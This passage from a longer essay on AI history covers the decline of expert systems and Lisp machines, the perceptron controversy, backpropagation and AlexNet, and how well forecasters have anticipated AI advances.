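The last row comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). It implies that about 3,000 rules changed each year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC designed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it. Growth on this scale is also evidence against Feigenbaum's figure of a few hundred rules, at least for a task in which the products keep changing.

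DEC found that ordinary programmers could not simply take over XCON's maintenance. The first group had 12 members, and the programmers among them needed about three months to become proficient in XCON's language. The group took about a year to manage without much help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, a figure Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an account by DEC's own team.

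That could still have been a bargain for DEC. If each of the 59 cost $100,000 a year (an assumption, and probably a generous one), the total was about $6 million, far less than the higher estimates of the savings, which were $25 million and $40 million a year. The lowest estimate works out at less than $7 million a year, which would barely have covered it. But much of this work doesn't shrink with the size of the business. At the same salaries, a company with a problem worth $1 million a year would gain nothing if it needed ten such people. Firms that had bought software to reduce their dependence on experts also had to hire AI specialists, whom the boom had made scarce and expensive.

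### Cheaper computers and a change of course at DARPA

Lisp machines lost their advantage as general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun improved quickly and software firms sold versions of Lisp that ran well on them. By 1987 some ordinary desktop computers were as powerful as the specialised machines, and customers had little reason to pay for special hardware. The market for Lisp machines, worth around half a billion dollars, collapsed within about a year.

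This was a failure of a kind of computer, and it is much weaker evidence about expert systems. An early hint of it came from XCON, which in 1980 took about 15 minutes of processor time per order on a VAX, with its rule interpreter written in Lisp. Tests suggested that a version in BLISS, a language for system software, would need about a minute and a half. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* treats the spread of personal computers as an opportunity for the field, with established suppliers such as Intellicorp and Inference Corporation moving their tools to PCs and new companies continuing to appear. Cheap machines let more people try expert systems, but they did not reduce the labour of keeping the rules up to date.

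Public money for AI fell soon after. Strategic Computing's results disappointed DARPA in most areas, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts added to the pressure. At the end of 1987 the agency gave up trying to build an autonomous land vehicle. Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office that same year. He believed the agency should back only technologies about to take off, didn't think AI was one of them, and cut AI's funding severely. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Haigh quotes, write that DARPA's leaders swept the initiative "under the carpet" and turned to high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for numerical work. Much of the initiative's billion dollars had gone into hardware, which made the change easier.

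These events came close to Drew McDermott's worst case, roughly on his schedule. Most Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s, Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the field, and the Fifth Generation project ended without reaching its original goals. The scenario was too bleak in places, since the Japanese government did not get out of computing at once, some start-ups survived, and AI research never lost all its funding. Schank's idea that complaints from disappointed executives would lead to funding cuts is harder to confirm. Companies were disappointed much as he expected, but DARPA had enough disappointments of its own to explain the cuts.

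Public attention fell along with funding. In Google's collection of printed English, "expert systems" was about as common as "artificial intelligence" at the peak in the late 1980s, and both phrases fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common as at the peak. Feigenbaum and the speech researcher Raj Reddy won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1994, but nobody in AI won it in the next sixteen years.

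Three of the four measures of a winter fell (private money, American government money and public attention), and attention stayed down for about two decades. The fourth, the research community, is an exception, or at least a doubtful case. In 1991 the ACM's model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should cover, although it gave them only nine hours of lectures. Despite this doubt, the late 1980s fit the definition of a winter far better than the 1970s do.

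### Why relational databases lasted

Failed start-ups and overpriced hardware are common in computing, so they don't explain why the whole market for expert-system software shrank. Haigh suggests a comparison with relational databases, programs that store information in linked tables and let users query it. Both technologies reached the market at about the same time, and both began as bold ideas whose practicality people disputed. Researchers in universities and companies built impressive prototypes, start-ups with university connections sold the technologies, and work on both earned Turing Awards. Relational databases, however, became standard in business, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the most successful companies in the world.

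Haigh's explanation is that most companies couldn't build up the skills to use expert systems well. That can't be quite the whole explanation, because databases needed specialists too, and companies hired large numbers of database administrators. The difficult part of a relational database is the software that stores, searches and protects the tables, and a supplier can build that once and sell it to both a bank and an airline. The equivalent software for an expert system was easy to build, but the rules were difficult, and every customer had to write its own because a bank, for example, couldn't use XCON's knowledge of VAX cabinets.

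Expert systems are also harder to change than databases. A clerk can add a customer to a database without knowing about the other customers, but adding a rule to an expert system may change the outcome of cases that other rules used to settle, as the third rule did in the MYCIN example. Careful design reduces this problem, and McDermott reported that some large extensions to XCON in 1980 required hardly any changes to its existing rules. By 1987, XCON had 6,200 rules and the problem had become serious.

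Some buyers may not have needed an expert system. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the 1984 panel that a company might spend months analysing how its specialists work and then realise that eighteen rules or a simple program would do. He thought AI should get some of the credit for the analysis, though that wouldn't have helped anyone who sold the software.

The comparison covers only one pair of cases, and Haigh chose it knowing how both turned out. Still, it suggests that "people lost faith in AI" is an incomplete explanation of the collapse, since a change of mood would not have ruined a product that most customers could afford to keep running.

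### What kept growing

Several lines of work did well in the same years. Speech recognition research, which DARPA had cut a decade earlier, made good progress under Strategic Computing. DARPA cancelled its vehicle project, but the work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab became an important basis for later self-driving vehicles. Strategic Computing also paid for DART, a planning program that the military used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War.

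Expert systems didn't disappear. DEC used one called SID to help design its VAX 9000 computer. According to LIMSWiki, SID generated 93% of the logic gates in the central processor. In 1994 Cyc moved to a private company, which still develops and licenses it. Its collection has grown to 30 million rules, but a single consistent store of everyday knowledge has proved impossible to build, and Cyc never became able to learn the rest by reading.

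In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh offers this as a warning about his own account, because English-language histories treat AI as almost entirely British and American. The Korean growth means the winter was not worldwide, though one country can't show how typical Britain and the United States were.

The printed record probably exaggerates the decline in another way. The name "artificial intelligence" was so closely associated with symbolic AI that people who worked on neural networks in the 1980s usually called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. A count of the phrase therefore misses them.

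## How neural networks fell out of favour and came back

Neural network researchers did well in the 1980s. In 1986 three of them drew wide attention to a way of training networks with several layers, and a year later the neural network community started its own conference. AI as a whole, however, was about to enter its winter. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. In the 1970s, by contrast, the AI research community had grown quickly, but hardly anyone in its leading laboratories worked on neural networks.

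The neglect of one method differs from a winter of the whole field because the money and students go to rival methods, often while the field is thriving. Neural networks are the best-known case of such neglect in AI, and people often cite them to argue that the next breakthrough will be an idea the field has abandoned.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The most famous early neural network was the Mark I Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. It was an image-recognition machine with a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights (connection strengths) and eight outputs.

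The basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold $\theta$. With two inputs, it outputs 1 when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$$

and 0 otherwise. The training procedure changes the weights only after a mistake. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the procedure raises the weights of the inputs that were on and lowers the threshold. In the opposite case it does the reverse. A theorem guarantees that this will find weights that classify every example correctly, provided such weights exist.

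For some very simple tasks they don't. Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A hall light with a switch at each end works like this, since flipping either switch changes the light. Suppose a single unit could compute it. Then:

- Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so $0 \le \theta$.
- Inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so $w_1 > \theta$.
- Inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so $w_2 > \theta$.

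Adding the last two lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$, and $2\theta \ge \theta$ because $\theta$ isn't negative. The unit therefore outputs 1 for inputs (1, 1), where exclusive-or is 0, so no choice of weights computes exclusive-or.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output, each with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

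| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers knew by the early 1960s that hidden units could do this, but they lacked a procedure for training those units. When the output of a network with hidden units is wrong, it isn't obvious which of the earlier weights caused the error.

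### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied a machine slightly more complicated than the single unit above. It had a layer of "association units" between the camera and the output, and each of these units was connected to some of the camera's points. Training changed only the weights from these units to the output. Such a machine could compute exclusive-or on two points, since an association unit connected to both points could do the job of the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert asked how many points a single association unit has to cover. A perceptron is attractive if each unit can handle a small patch of the image and the output only has to add up the results.

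Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot perform some tasks if the number of points connected to each association unit stays fixed as the image grows. One is parity, which means deciding whether the number of black points is odd or even. (Exclusive-or is parity for two points.) Parity requires at least one association unit to be connected to every point of the image, however large it is. Another is connectedness, which means deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. For this task too, the number of points per unit has to grow without limit as the image grows.

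The proof for connectedness is simple if each association unit covers only a small circle. It uses a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for one unit to cover both. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. The output unit adds a contribution $L$ from units near the left end, $R$ from units near the right end and $M$ from the rest, and reports "connected" if the total is above zero. To classify the original figure correctly, the perceptron needs $L + R + M \le 0$. Changing only the left end replaces $L$ with $L'$ and must bring the total above zero, so $L'$ is larger than $L$. By the same argument, $R'$ is larger than $R$. With both changes the total is larger still, so the perceptron reports "connected" for a figure that isn't. This is the same argument as the exclusive-or proof, with the two ends as the inputs.

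The theorems are correct, and they cover perceptrons with one layer of trainable weights. For networks with more trainable layers, the book offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Minsky and Papert added that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and that someone might still find a powerful learning theorem for such networks.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, writes that people interpreted the proofs in *Perceptrons* as showing that further progress in neural networks was impossible and that AI researchers had to abandon them.

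Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, a mathematician, objected in a 1970 review that people are bad at parity and connectedness too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two spirals, only one of them connected, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. That is a fair reply if the aim is to model human perception, but it doesn't help someone who wants a useful machine, and an ordinary program can solve both problems with little memory. Block's better point was that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Rosenblatt had openly discussed the limits of one-layer perceptrons for years and wanted to move on to networks with more layers and feedback.

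### How the argument ended

Two of the three main American groups had left neural network research before the book came out, according to interviews in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). This complicates the usual account, in which the book killed the research. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network, Minos, in 1966 and moved into robotics, then part of symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow, an engineer, had applied his learning rule to antennas and telephone systems, where it worked rather well. He considered the book good mathematics but told Olazaran that its results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had built.

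Rosenblatt was short of money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or millions. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt had failed to attract the larger sums "well before" Minsky and Papert's book, because he wasn't promising applications. However, a Cornell colleague said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research, ended the funding. The two men disagree about the amounts and the cause, but neither blames Minsky and Papert. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

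Olazaran argues that the evidence didn't force the controversy to end when it did. Either side could have kept defending its position, but symbolic AI won because it had ARPA's money, the best computers and a growing number of trained people. On this view, symbolic AI's superiority resulted from the end of the dispute, so it can't explain why the dispute ended.

This explains well how people came to treat a theorem about one layer as if it applied to all networks, since no mathematics supported that step. It explains less convincingly why the money went elsewhere. Perceptron researchers had looked for a way to train several layers for most of a decade and hadn't found one. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy and had no stake in symbolic AI, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. A sponsor in 1970 therefore had decent technical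 reasons to prefer something else, but not to rule out neural networks for good.

But the field did treat the subject as closed. Minsky boasted in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". A few people, such as Stephen Grossberg, did continue through the 1970s, mostly on their own. Papert (1988) later complained that the standard history had cast him in a "romantic story", and pointed out that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do.

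The clearest evidence of the verdict is in textbooks. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the most popular one of the late 1970s and left out neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which became its main rival, gave them two sentences, which Communications of the ACM quotes. She wrote that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from random networks, but "none of them have met with any degree of success", so she would not discuss them further. A student who learned AI from either book had no reason to suspect that neural networks might still succeed. The history *Neurons spike back* (2018) describes a long period in which the symbolic camp mocked and ostracised neural network researchers.

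### Backpropagation

Three years after Rich's book, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a short paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, a procedure for training networks with hidden layers. The procedure calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, a step Rosenblatt's generation had lacked.

To use it, the designer first replaces the threshold, at which a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, with a smooth curve. With a jump, a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so there is no way to tell whether the change was in the right direction. With a smooth curve, every small change in a weight changes the error slightly, and calculus gives the amount. In a network where one weight $w$ affects a hidden unit $h$, which affects the output $y$ and so the error $E$, the effect is a product of three simple factors:

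$$\frac{dE}{dw} = \frac{dE}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{dw}$$

The procedure starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the results from each layer to calculate those for the layer before it. When a unit feeds several others, the procedure adds up its effects through all of them. A single backward pass therefore gives the correction for every weight in the network. Testing the weights by changing them one at a time would take a separate run for each, which is impractical for a network with millions of weights.

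Unlike the perceptron's learning rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find a solution whenever there is one. It can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist. Minsky and Papert had left room for a powerful theorem to prove them wrong, but people changed their minds because backpropagation usually worked.

Backpropagation had also been discovered years before it became well known. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) say that several groups discovered it, and the earliest work they cite is by Paul Werbos, from 1974. If that is right, an answer to the best-known objection to neural networks had existed for nine years when Rich dismissed them. Hardly anyone was looking for it by then, which is perhaps the main harm in treating a question as closed.

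The revival of the late 1980s brought a second disappointment. Networks with many layers ought to have given the best results, but they were very hard to train from random starting weights, and many researchers concluded that it couldn't be done. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of labelled data and computing power.

### Convolutional networks and the years under another name

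In an ordinary network, every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional network instead has small detectors, each covering a patch a few pixels across, and applies the same detector at every position in the image. The network therefore has to learn to detect a vertical edge only once to find one anywhere in the image. Later layers combine the results into larger shapes. Kunihiko Fukushima described a network of this general type in 1980, and Yann LeCun of Bell Labs trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

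Applying the same small detectors across the whole picture greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, has 96 detectors of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights. If each of that layer's 290,400 units had a separate weight for each of the 150,528 input numbers, the layer would need about 44 billion. The design assumes that the same features are worth looking for everywhere in a picture, which is mostly true for photographs and handwriting.

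Bell Labs began its work on neural networks with data from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, and in 1996 the company NCR put the technology into its commercial cheque readers. Neural networks were therefore in commercial use sixteen years before their famous victory in 2012. They also had a small place in mainstream AI by the mid-1990s. In 1994 Haigh, then a student, interviewed the head of Manchester University's AI group, who described the field as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three islands of success, the most recent being neural nets. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard one, gave them one chapter out of 27.

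Researchers kept the label "machine learning" for this work, partly because the winter had given "artificial intelligence" a bad name. They worked in engineering and psychology departments as well as computer science, and mostly away from MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. By 2011 machine learning and the rest of AI were so separate that few machine learning specialists were interested when Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited them to join its programme committee.

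This partly protected the method from the winter but didn't make it popular. After a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a system using neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They add that most vision researchers assumed nobody would ever solve object recognition just by showing a network labelled examples.

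### AlexNet

Before about 2010, most collections of labelled images held tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built from web images, grew to more than 15 million pictures in about 22,000 categories. The researchers paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. An annual contest that began in 2010 used a subset with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.

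Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with a convolutional network of eight layers and 60 million parameters. They trained it on two graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel and that demand from video gamers had made cheap. Training took five or six days and about 90 passes through the images.

| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
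|---|---|
| Runner-up, an average of several classifiers using hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet network | 18.2% |
| Average of five such networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection | 15.3% |

The winning margin of almost 11 percentage points came partly from averaging several networks' predictions and from extra training data. A single network trained only on the contest's images would still have won by eight points. That estimate uses the network's error rate on the validation images, but the team found that validation and test error rates differed by no more than 0.1 points.

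The result depended on several separate techniques. The units used a simpler response curve, $\max(0, x)$, with which a small test network reached a given error six times faster than with an older curve. Dropout switched off half the units in certain layers at random during training, so that no unit could rely on a particular partner. Without it, the network memorised its training images too closely. The team also cut many shifted and mirrored patches out of each image, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. Removing any of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when only the network's first guess counted. This was good evidence that depth helped, although deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s.

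Krizhevsky and colleagues later called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Other teams switched to deep networks within a year or two, and by 2015 the error had fallen by another factor of three.

### What an informed observer could have foreseen

Someone who followed the field in 1990 would have known about backpropagation and LeCun's digit reader. They could reasonably have predicted that computers would keep getting faster and that commercial machines would read handwriting within about ten years. But the best available evidence was that very deep networks trained badly. The later revival depended on developments outside AI. Researchers collected millions of photographs from the web, which was not yet public in 1990, and used hardware that video game sales had paid for, which few people would have guessed.

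By 2005 much of the recipe for AlexNet had been published. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that the most important practice was to get as large a training set as possible, and the next most important was to use convolutional networks. They also enlarged their own training set with distorted copies of its images. AlexNet later did all three. An observer could have foreseen the direction from this, but not with much confidence, because characters on white paper are far easier to recognise than photographs of leopards and cherries, and no one yet had a suitable dataset for testing whether the advice carried over.

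By 2011 nearly everything that a neural network would need to win the ImageNet contest in 2012 was in place. The contest was in its second year, and Dan Cireşan and colleagues had published results from convolutional networks on graphics processors. In speech recognition, Hinton and two students had gone to Microsoft in 2009 and within months matched a transcription system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Dropout was the only major ingredient that first appeared in 2012. A forecaster who knew this could have given a neural network a good chance of winning the contest within a few years.

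The size of the win was harder to predict. On the 2010 contest images, the winner's top-5 error had been 28.2%, and the best published result since then was 25.7%. AlexNet reached 17.0% on the same images. Anyone who extended the existing trend would have expected roughly this much progress to take several more years. The right papers are also easy to pick out in retrospect. An observer in 2011 would have had to discount the encouraging papers on the methods that held the records at the time.

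### Do breakthroughs come from neglected methods?

Like neural networks, statistical methods for processing language were neglected and then came back. In the 1970s, when AI researchers thought that a program needed a great deal of knowledge to understand language, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM tried to recognise speech with statistics alone. Its system estimated from a large body of text how likely each word was to follow another, and used this to choose between words that sounded alike. Much of this text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. IBM then applied this approach to machine translation, which American sponsors had largely given up on after 1966. By about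 1992, statistical methods were the mainstream in language processing.

Selection bias makes two successes like these a poor reason to search for the next breakthrough among today's unpopular ideas. People remember and write histories of the neglected methods that later succeeded. Most of those that stayed unproductive are forgotten, often after receiving less than the two sentences Rich gave to neural networks.

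Communications of the ACM describes some approaches to AI that, unlike neural networks, haven't come back. Artificial life, the study of self-reproducing programs that mutate and compete for computer time, attracted a lot of interest in the early 1990s, and a 1996 textbook treated it as one of the three main approaches to AI. It fizzled as a discipline, as cybernetics had decades earlier. Genetic algorithms, which repeatedly recombine the best of a set of candidate solutions, were popular in the same years. They found uses in optimisation but have never been the dominant method. Hand-written rules have been out of favour in AI research for more than thirty years, though companies still use them as "business logic".

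In his last years, Rosenblatt worked on three unfashionable projects at once: perceptrons, a method for finding planets around other stars by measuring changes in starlight, and experiments on transferring memories between rats. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets from changes in starlight. The research on memory transfer collapsed when other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results. He thought all three were worth his time, so even a researcher with unusually good judgement about neglected ideas could not reliably tell which would work.

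Suppose a field has 40 neglected methods and one of them becomes dominant over the next twenty years. Historians will correctly say that the breakthrough came from a neglected method, but someone who had picked one of the 40 at random would have had only a 2.5% chance of being right. Histories of successful methods can show how often winners were once neglected. To estimate how often neglected methods win, a forecaster would also have to count the ones that failed, and no one has a full list of those.

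Sponsors see more of the failed methods than historians do. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers say they only needed "one more year" and another million dollars. He also had a theory that any programme makes 80% or 90% of its progress within its first few years. Neural networks are a major exception, but a sponsor who funded every such request would also have paid for many methods that made little further progress.

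Neglect alone is therefore a poor guide to which approaches will succeed. Neural networks and statistical speech recognition also both replaced hand-written knowledge with data and computation, which were getting cheaper, and both had some measurable success before they took over. These signs are more useful than unpopularity, but they don't reliably separate the approaches that succeeded from those that didn't. Genetic algorithms also replace expert knowledge with computation, and XCON, the expert system at DEC, had measurable success long before the market for such programs collapsed.

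The neural networks that came back were also different from those that had fallen out of favour. No one revived Rosenblatt's perceptron, with its fixed association units and single trainable layer. Someone who predicted in 1970 that neural networks would succeed would have been right forty years later, but only if they hadn't specified the perceptron. In the *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) even suggests that Minsky and Papert understood something that recent deep learning research is probably still missing.

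## What makes an advance a surprise, and how forecasters have done

AlexNet's winning margin in 2012 looks astonishing in retrospect, but hardly anyone had written down beforehand how likely they thought such a result was, so it is difficult to tell people who were wrong from people who had never considered the question. Their memories don't help much, because after an event many people feel they saw it coming. It is safer to call an outcome a surprise only if forecasts recorded beforehand gave it a low probability.

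### Measuring a surprise

If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to what then happened, the size of the surprise is

$$S = -\log_2 p$$

Surprise is measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads is a surprise of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The surprise is 0 if the forecaster was certain of the outcome and infinite if the forecaster called it impossible, so forecasters have good reason never to answer 0%.

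In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, a surprise of 3.5 bits. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3%, or 5.4 bits, which is slightly more surprising than a fair coin landing heads five times in a row.

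The size of a surprise depends on whose forecast one uses and when it was made, since someone asked in June 2025 would have known much more than someone asked in 2022. For a benchmark, the sensible measure of surprise is the forecast probability of a score at least as high as the one reached, because any exact score is improbable.

A low probability that comes true isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated outcomes should expect one of them to happen. On average, such a forecaster expects a surprise of

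$$0.023 \times 5.44 + 0.977 \times 0.034 \approx 0.16 \text{ bits}$$

per question. Only an average well above that, over many questions, is good evidence of overconfidence.

### Timing, method and consequences

A forecaster can be wrong about when an advance will happen, how people will achieve it, or what will follow from it. Four famous advances differ a lot in which of these forecasters got wrong. Almost nobody published probabilities for any of the four, so we don't know how surprising they were in bits.

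In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. By the mid-1990s the timing was not very surprising, because chess programs had been improving for decades and Deep Blue had already won a game against Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue's method and the consequences of its win differed more from what AI's pioneers had expected. Muehlhauser quotes a recollection that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intellect. Deep Blue won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, and its victory led to very little outside chess.

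The main surprise about AlphaGo was its timing. In March 2016 the program, built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach, and specialists had commonly guessed that a win was about ten years away. Lee himself expected to win easily. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. Both techniques were known, but few people had expected the combination to work so well so soon. DeepMind had announced in January that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, so a careful observer would have raised its odds before the match began.

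GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is mostly a case of unforeseen consequences. It was a transformer much like its predecessor, but more than a hundred times as large. Its loss was about what a scaling law would have predicted, but the law gave no indication of what a model with that loss could do. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. The blog Planned Obsolescence notes that when MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, came out in September 2020, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 44%.

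The reasoning models of 2024 were a surprise in both timing and method. OpenAI trained o1 and then o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recalls that scores on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, so many people expected meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024, o3 scored about 76%. The improvement came from a change in training, so anyone looking for a new architecture would have missed it.

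The definition is hard to apply to a later version of the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5% among leading models when it released the test in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic's model of that name reached 30% in July. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for that model in early September, using the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the games. Scores rose extremely fast, but no widely known forecast gave a probability for this rise, so $p$ and $S$ are both undefined.

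The definition is meant to exclude probabilities worked out after the event, so it seems better to call the gain fast and not rate how surprising it was, even though somebody who remembered how o3 had jumped from 5% to 76% on the older puzzles might have given a similar jump a decent chance. As a result, the record covers only questions somebody thought to ask. This is a serious limitation for new methods, because nobody can ask about a method they haven't imagined.

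### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known forecasts from AI's first decades predicted progress too early, though some were less clearly wrong than their reputation suggests. In the talk where he made his chess prediction, Simon also said that within ten years a computer would write music of "considerable aesthetic value". In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do".

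Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs in which they would have a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This is only a partial defence. Comparative advantage can let people keep some jobs even if machines can do all of them, so the passage is compatible with the literal reading. If Simon meant his prediction literally, he was wrong by 1980.

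Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, that means the late 1990s, when Deep Blue could play chess but do nothing else. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate sixteen years later, expecting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

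The most extravagant forecast of the period probably shouldn't count. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". He had an obvious interest in denying it, and his recollection decades later that he had expected anything from four to four hundred years is hard to check. But the article was careless enough to make his denial believable. The reporter misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, claimed it could almost explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

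A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field believed. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level.

| Expected wait in 1972 | Share of respondents | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

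More than half of the respondents' predictions were too early. But the largest group expected to wait more than half a century, much longer than Simon's twenty years or Minsky's single generation. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so we can't calculate how surprised they should have been.

The quotations also come from an unusual set of people. Most early publications on AI didn't mention timing, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about it than optimists. About 70% of the 65 published forecasts he examined came from the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, or interviews that one man conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only three individual forecasts dated from 1971 to 1992. Some informed people were sceptical, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would not get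 much further. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons, but admits he can't be sure he would have been persuaded at the time.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had built AlexNet with his students, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton had a point about image recognition, since programs can match specialists at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of scan. He was much further off about the consequences, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a hospital needs a system that can handle unusual cases and that someone will take responsibility for.

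### Forecasts that came too late

Once researchers began to ask for numerical forecasts on specific tests, they mostly found the opposite error, with forecasts that were too low. Planned Obsolescence describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021, in which superforecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks. They expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. The best score on MATH, a set of problems from American high-school math contests, was about 7% at the start of 2021. The superforecasters predicted 13% for June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the score was 50%.

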